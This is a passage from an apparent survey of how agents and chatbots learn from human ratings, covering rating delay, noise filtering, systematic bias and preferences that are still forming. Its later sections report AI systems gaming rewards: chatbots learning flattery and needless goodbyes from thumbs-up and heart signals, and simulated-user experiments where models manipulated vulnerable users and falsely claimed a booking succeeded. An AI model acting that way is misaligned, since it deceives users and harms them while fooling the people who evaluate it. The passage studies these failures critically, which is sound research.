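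Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the part of the network that processes images before any person was involved. They collected screens from a program that played at random and trained two networks together, one to compress the screens into 100 numbers and the other to rebuild the screens from those numbers. They kept the compressing network, called the encoder, and froze its 76,035 weights. A small network on top of the encoder predicts the rating for each of the four possible actions, and the ratings only have to determine this network's weights, of which there are about 2,000.

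To allow for late ratings, Deep TAMER reduces a weighted loss for each recent step,

w · [Ĥ(s,a) − h]²,

where h is the rating, Ĥ(s,a) is the predicted rating for that step, and w is the probability that the person meant that step. Warnell and colleagues assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely. The game ran at about 20 steps a second, so a single button press applied to about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. The original TAMER instead compared the rating with a weighted sum of its predictions for all these steps.

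The long window suited the game because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the action that mattered. When the researchers tried a distribution that put most of the weight on the last second, the agents did worse.

Deep TAMER updates its network as soon as a rating arrives, so the person sees some effect. It also updates every ten steps on ratings drawn from the replay buffer. People rated about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network received about four updates from new ratings and ten from stored ones. The buffer kept every rating until the end of the session.

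Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes and gave about 1,000 ratings. After seven minutes, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' own average, and by the end it also exceeded a professional game tester's. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Double DQN and A3C, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score, made no progress in the same 15 minutes. According to Warnell and colleagues, these algorithms still fail at Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps, and 15 minutes of play is only about 18,000 steps. TAMER with its original linear model also failed, although people trained it too.

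This is good evidence that ratings from one sitting can train a small network on top of a ready-made encoder, but it comes from a single game with an obvious goal. The trainers already knew that knocking down more pins is better, so they had no preference to discover. The study also didn't test the encoder and the buffer separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The trainers had also practised before the real session, each playing two games of Bowling and then rating an agent for ten minutes, after which the experimenter reset it. At the same pace, those ten minutes would produce more than 600 ratings per person, none of which trained the final agent. The 15-minute result therefore shows what someone can teach after they have settled how to rate. A user at the synthesizer has no practice session, so her first ratings go straight into the buffer.

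### Ratings twice a second

Later work suggests that Bowling can be easy to learn. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used a modified version in which the agent decides once per roll where to start, when to curve the ball and in which direction. All the methods it tested did about equally well, including one that learned from the score without human help. Deep TAMER's advantage in the original game probably came partly from that game's controls, which made it hard to learn from the score.

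Zhang and colleagues then used two harder games, in which an agent had to find a treasure in a maze or catch another player hiding there. They recruited 50 people with no training in the task. Each person watched the agent for ten minutes and rated it by moving a mouse over a scale from −1 to 1 instead of pressing buttons. The program added these ratings to the game's reward. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the person's ratings, and it supplied them after the ten minutes were up.

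In these two games, the agents succeeded up to 40 percentage points more often than agents trained with an improved version of Deep TAMER. People who had scored well on tests of skills such as mental rotation trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues argue that a continuous scale carries more information than buttons. That is true in principle, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale, because their agent also received the game's reward for reaching the target, while the Deep TAMER agent had only the ratings.

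In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for a better way to use the same recordings. They found that a person often rated near-identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suggest that people at first reward an agent for trying and later expect results. That is plausible, but inattention could also explain the mismatched ratings.

To allow for shifting standards, Ji and Chen compare each rating only with others from the same few seconds. A window of ten ratings covers five seconds, and the program compares every possible pair in it, which gives 45 comparisons. Two ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. A reward model then learns from these comparisons with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the windows, which gives some support to the idea that standards shift.

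The 45 comparisons contain no more information than the ten ratings they come from. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a full ranking without ties contains at most 22 bits. The gain comes from discarding the part of each rating that depends on the person's standard at that moment. For the 15 people with the highest test scores, learning from comparisons worked better than learning directly from the ratings in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure game.

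Ji and Chen got the most reliable results by training a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and combining their outputs by vote. In both maze games, this beat a reward that experts had designed by hand. However, it took more than eight hours of rating in total for each maze game, and it assumes that everyone wants the same thing. That assumption is reasonable for finding a treasure, but not for designing sounds, where one designer's taste can differ from that of 49 other people without being wrong.

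The windows would be hard to use with yes/no buttons. Two yeses or two nos are a tie, so ten ratings give at most 25 informative comparisons instead of 45. The小 number of ratings per window is a more serious problem. Someone who presses a button every 2.6 seconds gives about two ratings in five seconds. A window with ten of her ratings would last 26 seconds, which gives her standard more time to change.

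*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) avoids the time pressure by having participants rate a fixed set of recorded clips of simulated robots. Its method, R4, learned significantly faster than competing methods in both tasks and did nearly as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores, so their ratings reflected something that the score left out. Rating a fixed set of clips suits a known task, but a user who is exploring needs the agent to respond.

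### Bad examples that need no rating

An untrained agent mostly does things that nobody would approve of, so a person rating it gives many predictable "no" answers. Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training), removes the need for these ratings. They let a simulated robot move at random for 50,000 steps, label every step with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model on these labels before any person is involved.

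The agent then trains briefly on the same data. This changes its behaviour, so the first clips a person sees don't just show more of the same random movement. The researchers left out one stage at a time and found that both matter. They also found that 5,000 random steps of bad data helped less than 15,000 or 50,000.

In three simulated walking and running tasks, SDP learned better than Deep TAMER. With as few as 60 ratings, it ended up about as good as an agent with access to the true reward. However, a program calculated these ratings from the true reward. They were also numerical scores for whole clips, and one score can carry several times as much information as a yes or no. In a separate test with sixteen people, SDP again beat the method without pre-training, but the participants gave pairwise comparisons. Nobody has yet shown that 60 yes/no ratings from a person would be enough.

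The method assumes that random behaviour is bad, which is nearly always right for a robot that has to walk. If a user accepts 2% of random synthesizer sounds, 98% of the free labels would also be right. But people often use random sounds to find out what they like. In the earlier example, the user changed their mind after hearing a bright, plucked tone that turned up by accident. A reward model that had already learned to give every random sound the lowest score would make such a discovery less likely.

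### Choosing what to ask

A program can also reduce the number of ratings it needs by asking about outputs whose rating it can't predict. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2022) prove how many ratings this can save when the answers are yes or no and some are wrong.

Their algorithm first explores the environment without any ratings and collects a pool of states and actions. It then chooses its questions one at a time:

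1. Take all the models of the user that give nearly the same predictions for the questions chosen so far.
2. For every state and action in the pool, find the largest disagreement between any two of these models.
3. Add the one with the largest disagreement to the list of questions.

The user answers the whole list at the end. The algorithm then fits a model to the answers, labels an action good if the model predicts a chance of yes above 50%, and plans using those labels.

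Suppose that the user's chance of saying yes depends on d features through a simple linear formula, that a task lasts T steps, and that the user gives the right answer with a probability of at least ½ + Δ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of ratings needed grows in proportion to

T · d² / Δ².

This formula doesn't include the size of the environment or the accuracy that the final policy has to reach. Once the algorithm has the correct yes or no for every action, further ratings can't improve it. Higher accuracy does require more steps in the environment, where the agent learns what its actions lead to. In one simulation, the algorithm needed about 2,000 steps but only about 150 ratings to find a policy within 0.01 of the best. To get within 0.02, it needed about 70 ratings, while an algorithm that didn't choose its questions needed about 200.

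Careful choice cut the number of ratings by almost two thirds, though in a small simulated problem with a simulated user. The proof also assumes that the user's chance of saying yes to a given sound never changes, and that she is never equally likely to say yes or no, because Δ would then be zero. A sound designer may not meet these conditions. The algorithm also fixes its whole list before the first rating, so it can't adapt to a surprising yes. Coroiu and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may also give less informative ratings when they have to respond to prompts than when they choose when to rate.

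### Starting from demonstrations

An agent's behavior is worth rating when the agent already does the task reasonably well. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, built such an agent for a game in which two players collect sets of cards. A human leader types instructions, such as which card to fetch, and the agent carries them out. The leader can press a button for good or bad at any time while the agent moves.

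The agent first learned to imitate people, using 8,790 instructions from 456 games between two humans. Suhr and Artzi then ran 11 rounds. In each round, people played with the current agent, then the researchers trained a new one from scratch on the demonstrations and all the ratings so far. As with the synthesizer, training considered only the immediate reward. To extend the ratings to more actions, the program gave each unrated action the reward of the next rated one if it came within eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82% without increasing the error rate of about 7%. In a later comparison, however, this step helped only slightly.

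Over the 11 rounds, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this gain came from the leaders learning to give instructions the agent could handle. To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi brought back the first agent at the end and randomly assigned people to play with either it or the last one. The first agent now got 70.4% right and the last one 83.6%, so the leaders' adaptation accounted for roughly a fifth of the improvement.

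A shorter experiment shows how much the starting point matters. An agent trained on about a quarter of the demonstrations began at 34.8% and reached 64.2% after five rounds. It improved faster than the better-prepared agents but still ended below where they had started. In the first round, players rated only 2% of their games with it positively, and few people would keep using a product like that long enough to improve it.

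The ratings also became less informative as the agent improved. In the first round, about 18% of the rated actions got a negative rating, so a rating carried at most 0.69 bits of information on average. By the last round, the share had fallen to about 7%, and the limit to 0.37 bits. The few negative ratings were still important. When the researchers trained an agent without them, it got 76.8% correct in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the agent that used both kinds.

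This agent learned from far more than a few hundred ratings. The 11 rounds took 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions and cost almost $16,000. The agent had to understand new instructions from many people, which is a much bigger task than finding one sound for one person. The ratings were still good value, because people gave them while playing. In the shorter experiment, an agent that learned from ratings did as well as one trained only on demonstrations, with less than half as many demonstrations.

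### Starting from a trained generator

The closest match to the synthesizer comes from work on image generation. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) started from Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. Stable Diffusion had already learned from a huge collection of images what roses and vases look like, so the ratings only had to teach it what one person wanted from one prompt.

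In each round, the user sees a batch of 64 images, marks the good ones and picks the best of them. A small network learns to place the good images close to the best one and the others further away. Each image's reward is its closeness to the best one, which turns a yes or no into a graded score. The next batch starts from slightly altered copies of the noise that produced the good images, with half of the batch based on the best one.

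After eight rounds, the user has rated 512 images. The table shows how often the results met the user's requirements, averaged over three people. It also includes two alternatives that take less work: having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt and training the generator on just four images the user selected.

| Prompt | Original generator | Rewritten prompt | Four selected images | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
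| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 80.7% |
| A black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| A narcissus and its reflection in water | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 99.5% |

These are large gains for the rose and the cat. For the mountains, a better prompt worked nearly as well without any ratings, so it is worth trying easier methods before asking anyone for 512 ratings.

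The original generator already met the requirements 35% to 42% of the time. At those rates, a yes/no rating can carry 0.94 to 0.98 bits, almost the maximum of 1 bit, from the first batch. Drawing hands was harder. Only 11.9% of hands looked normal before training, and training on 1,152 ratings raised this to 34.2%. That is modest, but an earlier method, D3PO, needed about 5,000 ratings to reach 33.3%.

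HERO's user rates each image yes or no and also picks the best image in each batch, and that pick matters. For the narcissus, rewarding every good image with 1 and every other image with 0 gave a success rate of 78%, compared with 91% for the full method. Even the 78% version still used the best image to choose the noise for the next batch. Eight picks, each from at most 64 images, add no more than 48 bits to the 512 ratings, so one extra click per batch appears to help a lot for the little information it adds.

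Relying too heavily on that click can make the results worse. When Hiranaka and colleagues based every new image of the cat on the current best one, results varied widely early in training, and the final success rate was lower than with the half-and-half mix. They warn that the model can settle on a mediocre result this way. Their users at least knew from the start that they wanted a black cat in a box. A user who is still deciding what she wants might pick a favourite in the first batch that she would reject by the fourth, when most of the images on her screen would already be variations on it.

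## Wrong ratings: random error and systematic error

Some of a user's ratings will be wrong, meaning that she would answer differently with full attention and all the facts. A random error is a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, that is equally likely for any output at any time. A systematic error is a tendency to rate some kinds of output too high or too low, such as saying yes to a sound because it is louder than the last one. Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. Ratings that change because the user is still finding out what she likes are neither kind of error, since each may have been right when she gave it.

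### What slips cost

Suppose the user presses the wrong button with probability e, whatever she is rating. If she means to say yes to a kind of sound with probability p, the share of yeses that reaches the program is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Suppose she means to accept 80% of good sounds and 30% of bad ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If e is 20%, the program receives a yes for 68% of good sounds and 38% of bad ones, a gap of 30 points. The slips multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, or 0.6, but good sounds still get a yes more often than bad ones.

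The chance variation in an average of n ratings is proportional to 1/√n, so detecting a gap half as wide between two averages takes four times as many ratings. If users slip at random in a fraction e of their ratings, the gap narrows to 1 − 2e times its original width, and the number of ratings needed is multiplied by about 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Share of ratings that are slips | Gap shrinks to | Ratings needed | What 235 ratings are worth |
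|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 × | 235 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 × | 150 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 × | 85 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 × | 38 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 × | 9 |

The figures are approximate because they depend on chance variation being about the same with and without slips, which is nearly true when yeses and noes are both common. Kong and Yang's formula for the number of ratings has the same form, since their Δ is ½ − e.

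Slips may also be more common on good outputs than on bad ones, or the reverse. What matters then is the difference

J = (chance of a yes for a good output) − (chance of a yes for a bad output).

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how J affects a standard way of training language models, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those with above-average rewards. If J is above zero, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero, and a smaller J only slows this down. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if it is below zero, bad answers take over. They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and corrupted the pass/fail results by controlled amounts. Those results came from automatic checks, but the argument applies to any yes/no rating.

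The direction of the error affects the last stage of learning. With a perfect check, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. If the check rejects some good answers, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. Once nearly all answers are good, most "no" ratings are mistakes, so the learner gains little information from them.

These results apply to the long run. A user who stops after 235 ratings doesn't reach that point, so slower learning leaves her with a worse agent.

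### When more ratings make things worse

Suppose a chatbot can give a correct but curt answer, which gets a yes from 60% of users, or a wrong but flattering one, which gets a yes from 70%. J is then −0.1. With ten ratings of each answer, the wrong one gets more yeses about 60% of the time. With 100 ratings of each, it does so about 92% of the time, and with 1,000 it is practically certain to. If some users also press the wrong button, the gap narrows, and the learner still settles on the wrong answer but takes longer to do so.

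The users pressed the button they meant to press, so searching for slips doesn't help here. To correct the ranking, the designer needs information that the ratings don't contain, such as a fact-checker's judgement or a later report on whether the advice worked.

### Finding the slips

When errors are random, a program can try to find the wrong ratings by looking for ones that don't fit the rest. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, do this by adding a second network, a classifier, to Deep COACH. The classifier takes a state and an action and predicts the probability of a yes. It first trains on a small set of correct ratings. The program then repeats these steps:

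1. Let the agent act, ask the teacher for a rating at fixed intervals, and store each rating in the replay buffer.
2. Draw a random batch of ratings from the buffer.
3. For each rating, calculate the loss −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the teacher's actual answer.
4. Keep the ratings with the smallest losses. If 30% of ratings are wrong, keep 70% of the batch.
5. Take some of the ratings with the largest losses and flip them, so that a yes becomes a no and a no becomes a yes.
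6. Train both the policy and the classifier on the kept and flipped ratings.

If the classifier gives a move a 95% chance of a yes, a yes rating has a loss of 0.05 and a no rating has a loss of 3.0. The program will probably treat that no as a slip and change it to a yes, which must be the correct rating if the no is wrong. The method relies on neural networks usually fitting broad patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a large loss early in training is a sign that the rating is wrong.

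Li and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Door Key, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In Lunar Lander, it has to land a spacecraft without crashing. The teacher was a program that rated an action "yes" if it matched an expert policy's choice and "no" otherwise. The researchers flipped a fixed share of these ratings at random.

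Deep COACH without the filter coped with errors only when ratings were plentiful. In Cart Pole with unlimited ratings, it still learned, though slowly, when 40% of them were wrong. With a limited number, it did much worse and lost some of what it had learned. The table above suggests this result, since a learner needs about 25 times as many ratings when 40% of them are slips.

When 20% of ratings were wrong, CANDERE-COACH's filter made little difference in Cart Pole and Door Key, where Deep COACH also did well if its buffer included the correct starter ratings. At 30%, CANDERE-COACH did better than Deep COACH on all three tasks. At 40%, it still did best, but its results in Cart Pole were unstable, and its average score in Lunar Lander ended below 200, the level that counts as a successful landing.

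The method depends heavily on its starter set, which had between 25 and 40 ratings in Cart Pole. By the flip formula, 35 correct ratings are equivalent to about 875 ratings with 40% errors. The starter set doesn't explain the whole result, because Deep COACH had the same set in its buffer and still did badly at the higher error rates. But the filter works poorly without a good start. With 30% errors and 25 starter ratings, a classifier that stopped training after the starter set kept a selection in which about 70% of ratings were right, about the same share as before filtering. When the classifier went on training with the agent, the share of correct ratings in its selection rose to about 95%. Starter sets with 10% or 20% errors also worked, but performance began to suffer at 30%.

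CANDERE-COACH also needs the share of wrong ratings as an input, because that share determines how many ratings it keeps. It assumes that this share never changes, that every rating is equally likely to be wrong, and that each action in each state has a single correct rating. No person has yet trained an agent with it. A user who has just changed her mind would give the kind of unexpected ratings that the program flips.

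### The same idea for comparisons

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, filter pairwise comparisons in a similar way, but without a starter set or a known error rate. They calculate how large the loss on a wrong choice should be. Suppose the reward model's loss on correct choices is never more than ρ. It then gives every correct choice a probability of at least e^−ρ (here e is the base of natural logarithms), which leaves at most 1 − e^−ρ for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong choice is therefore at least

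−ln(1 − e^−ρ) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

For example, if the model gives every correct choice a probability of at least 90%, a wrong choice has a loss of at least 2.3. RIME trains on comparisons whose loss is below a threshold like this one. It estimates ρ from the comparisons it accepted in the previous update, and adds an allowance because the agent's changing behaviour also produces correct comparisons with large losses. The allowance is largest at the start. RIME flips a choice only if the model gave it a probability below one in a thousand, and ignores comparisons that fall between the two thresholds.

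A filter based on a bad model will throw out good comparisons, so RIME also prepares the reward model. Before anyone compares clips, the agent explores, and the reward model learns to predict how unfamiliar each situation is. On a simulated walking task with 30% errors, the average score rose from 431 to 457 with the filter alone, to 483 with this preparation alone, and to 741 with both.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, in six simulated robot tasks with random error rates of 10% to 30%. Averaged over the error rates, RIME pressed a button successfully 86% of the time, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. In a hammering task, the figures were 42% and 26%. In one of the running tasks, the two methods did equally well.

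The filter reduces the harm from errors but doesn't remove it. With 10,000 comparisons in the button task, RIME's success rate was 99.9% at 10% errors and 38.8% at 30%. Using 20,000 comparisons raised the rate at 30% errors to 80%. That doubling is less than the fourfold increase the flip formula suggests, but 20,000 comparisons are still far more than one person would give.

In another test, five students with no background in robotics compared clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Their choices disagreed with an expert's formula for a good backflip nearly 40% of the time. With RIME, the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 comparisons, and it did much better than with PEBBLE.

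By the flip formula, 100 comparisons of which 40% are wrong at random are worth about four correct ones. Four comparisons seem too few to teach a backflip, so the students' disagreements with the scoring formula probably weren't random. Many may have involved pairs of clips that were about equally good, where a wrong choice does little harm. The students may also have valued something the scoring formula left out.

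### Asking several people

If several people rate the same output, the program can compare their answers. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, give each trainer a trust score

(α + 1) / (α + β + 2),

where α grows when the trainer's answer matches the group's verdict and β grows when it doesn't. A new trainer starts at 0.5. The program weights each yes or no by these scores and calculates how likely each answer is to be right. If the probabilities are 90% for yes and 10% for no, the difference is 0.8, and the program will ask about that action again with a probability of 1 − 0.8, or 20%, the next time it comes up. With 50 simulated trainers of varying reliability, this gave more accurate verdicts than a majority vote.

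An experiment with real annotators at Meta provides some evidence that random disagreement does little harm in training but can make progress almost impossible to measure. Nie and colleagues asked three people to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using the choice of one annotator picked at random. Both models predicted about 71% of unanimous choices correctly, compared with 67% for a model without this training. When the test also used a single annotator's choices, the trained models scored 59% to 60% and the model without this training scored 59%.

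Asking several people only helps if they make different mistakes. MTIRL gives higher trust scores to trainers who agree with the group, so if most trainers share a bias, those who follow it most closely will get the highest scores. The method is also of limited use for matters of taste, as is Ji and Chen's vote among reward models.

### Errors that follow a pattern

People's mistakes often depend on what they are looking at. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with such mistakes in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, their simulated teacher made more errors when two clips looked alike. In another, the errors depended on how strongly the robot drove its joints in each clip. In a third, they occurred on the comparisons where the reward model's predictions were least certain.

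RIME did much worse with some of these errors than with random ones, and in most settings methods without any filter did better. There were exceptions. On a walking task, for example, RIME handled errors linked to the force on the joints better than random flips. The general result makes sense because a network can learn a regular pattern of mistakes just as it learns a regular pattern of preferences. The wrong ratings then have small losses and pass the filter, while the filter treats the right ratings that contradict them as errors. A designer who doesn't know what kind of errors to expect therefore can't tell whether a filter will help or hurt.

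### Hearts at the end of a conversation

The clearest examples of systematic error come from chatbots with millions of users, which collect so many ratings that random errors matter little. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million chatbot messages, a tenth of which had received a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each in at least a million exchanges with users.

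| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts per message | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that an increase of 28% means about 280 more per million messages. Even with a million exchanges per version, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%.

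The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned this connection, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts wished them well and said goodbye turn after turn. Another million ratings from the same users wouldn't solve the problem, because they would contain the same connection between hearts and goodbyes.

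Hearts were also a poor guide to content. The reward model could hardly distinguish true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals because people seldom reward refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases from the training data, but this helped only slightly. Even with separate rewards for safety and helpfulness, the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions that used hearts.

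The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth lowered models' accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the prompt included something the user believed. That study didn't train on users' ratings, but it suggests that a chatbot trained to sound kinder may also become less willing to correct people.

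### Why thumbs-up makes a poor target

Nie and colleagues worked on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a small study, the scores of their thumbs-up model went up and down with those of their main reward model. They nevertheless concluded that models of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
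- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the model favours flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play or making images, attract a different share of thumbs-up from others. The model can make good predictions by recognising the activity, without judging the quality of the answer.
- A user who is already happy with the conversation is more likely to approve of the next message, so the model gives too much weight to earlier turns.

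In each case the rating depends partly on something other than the answer. The third and fourth problems would remain even if every user gave honest, careful ratings, because the reward model is trained only to predict a yes, whatever caused it.

Training also pushed a reward model's score too high in the team's twelfth version. The reward model gave the new version's answers the higher score 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. In a week-long live test, one measure of chatbot use hardly changed and another fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. This reward model relied mainly on annotators' comparisons, so careful raters don't prevent the problem either.

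The team uses the thumbs-up model only to help select training examples. This is safer than using it as the reward in reinforcement learning, because selection can only choose among answers that existing models have already written. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers and moving towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that a user has rated.

### The update to GPT-4o

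OpenAI found a similar problem only after releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control. It hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

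OpenAI's account is more informative about why testing failed. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers, and how much they used it. But if people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a test that counts their approval has the same bias as the training. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions.

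In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a release over serious behaviour problems, even when users' ratings are good.

Flattery may have sources other than thumbs-up buttons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether language models flatter users before any training on human judgements. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. Datasets of comparisons also rewarded this kind of behaviour. Replacing users' ratings with annotators' choices may therefore reduce the problem without solving it.

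### Learning which users to manipulate

A bias shared by only a few users can still seriously harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model and used KTO to train it on those with especially good or bad ratings.

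In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, a chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging harmful behaviour and the booking chatbot was claiming to have booked the ticket.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving everyone else suitable advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions differed in other ways.

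If 2% of all ratings were random slips, the learner would need only about 9% more ratings and would still learn the right behaviour. The biased 2% had such an effect because the model could recognise who was likely to give them. Those users said yes to encouragement more often than to good advice, so J was negative for them, and the other 98% of users provided no evidence to the contrary. The problem would not show up in an average over all users.

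Two remedies helped less than the researchers expected. The harmful behaviour remained even when standard safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training set, though the model scored better on tests for flattery and toxicity. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

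The researchers used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Paid annotators are harder for a model to target, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, whereas a chatbot that stores details about its users has a good deal.

Standard tests didn't reveal the manipulation, so later research on measuring manipulation is relevant, although that research doesn't study training on users' ratings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. It measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and decisions change. Both measures matter for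 a chatbot trained on ratings, because it might manipulate very few people but do so effectively.

### What users' ratings are good for

Users' ratings come from people using the product for their own purposes, which is an advantage that is hard to replace. Annotators follow instructions written by the developer, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not match what ordinary users want. Users' ratings also keep arriving as the product and its users change.

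Users' ratings do contain information about satisfaction. Han and colleagues compared the ratings new users gave on their first day with Meta's chatbot with whether they were still using it in their second week. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. Users might also stay because a chatbot flatters them.

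Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, so it is useful for comparing versions before release. But none of the ten had trained directly on hearts, so the result doesn't show that a high score still means a better chatbot once a chatbot is trained to raise that score, and the goodbyes suggest that it may not.

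Single ratings are also nearly as useful as comparisons when there are enough of them. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it yes if it was the preferred answer and no if it wasn't. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at choosing the better answer than one trained on the original pairs. The difference was larger with little data and became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

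A no may be more reliable than a yes. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while its problems in April came from answers that people liked. Developers can use thumbs-down ratings to find failures for someone to examine, without making the chatbot seek approval. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a chatbot for a heart only when its answer also has a high helpfulness score, but they haven't tested this yet. The chatbot could then be rewarded for saying goodbye to a user who was leaving, but not to one who had just asked a question.

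## What it means for a preference to be still forming

Suppose the user at the synthesizer says no to a bright sound early in the session and yes to a nearly identical one half an hour later, and neither press was a mistake. Her judgement has changed, which could have happened in at least four ways.

A user who comes to favor bright sounds may have liked them all along and needed to hear a few to find out. She may have had no opinion until the agent played one and she had to answer yes or no. Her taste may have changed with time, for example because she got tired of muffled sounds. Or the agent may have changed it by playing so many bright sounds that she came to like them.

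| Why her rating changed | Was there a right answer at the start? | What the early "no" means now |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: she found out about a fixed taste | Yes, the answer she would give after enough listening | She was wrong about her own taste |
| Construction: she formed a preference because she had to answer | No | She gave one of several answers she could have given |
| Change over time: her taste moved by itself | Yes, but only for that moment | She was right then, and the rating is out of date |
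| Influence: the agent's sounds moved her taste | Yes, but only for that moment | She was right then, and it is debatable whether the new taste should replace the old |

A program that uses only a user's latest ratings does well if she was discovering a fixed taste, and those ratings should still hold next week. If her taste changes with time, the latest ratings are the best available but will also go out of date. If she is constructing her preference, the program may be replacing one arbitrary answer with another. If the agent influenced her, the program counts it as a success to satisfy a preference it partly caused. Several of these processes can happen in one session, so the evidence for each is worth examining separately.

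### Preferences that people make up when asked

Most of the psychological evidence is about how people construct preferences. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) retells a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks that preferences for complex or unfamiliar things are often like the third umpire's pitches, in that they don't exist until someone has to state them.

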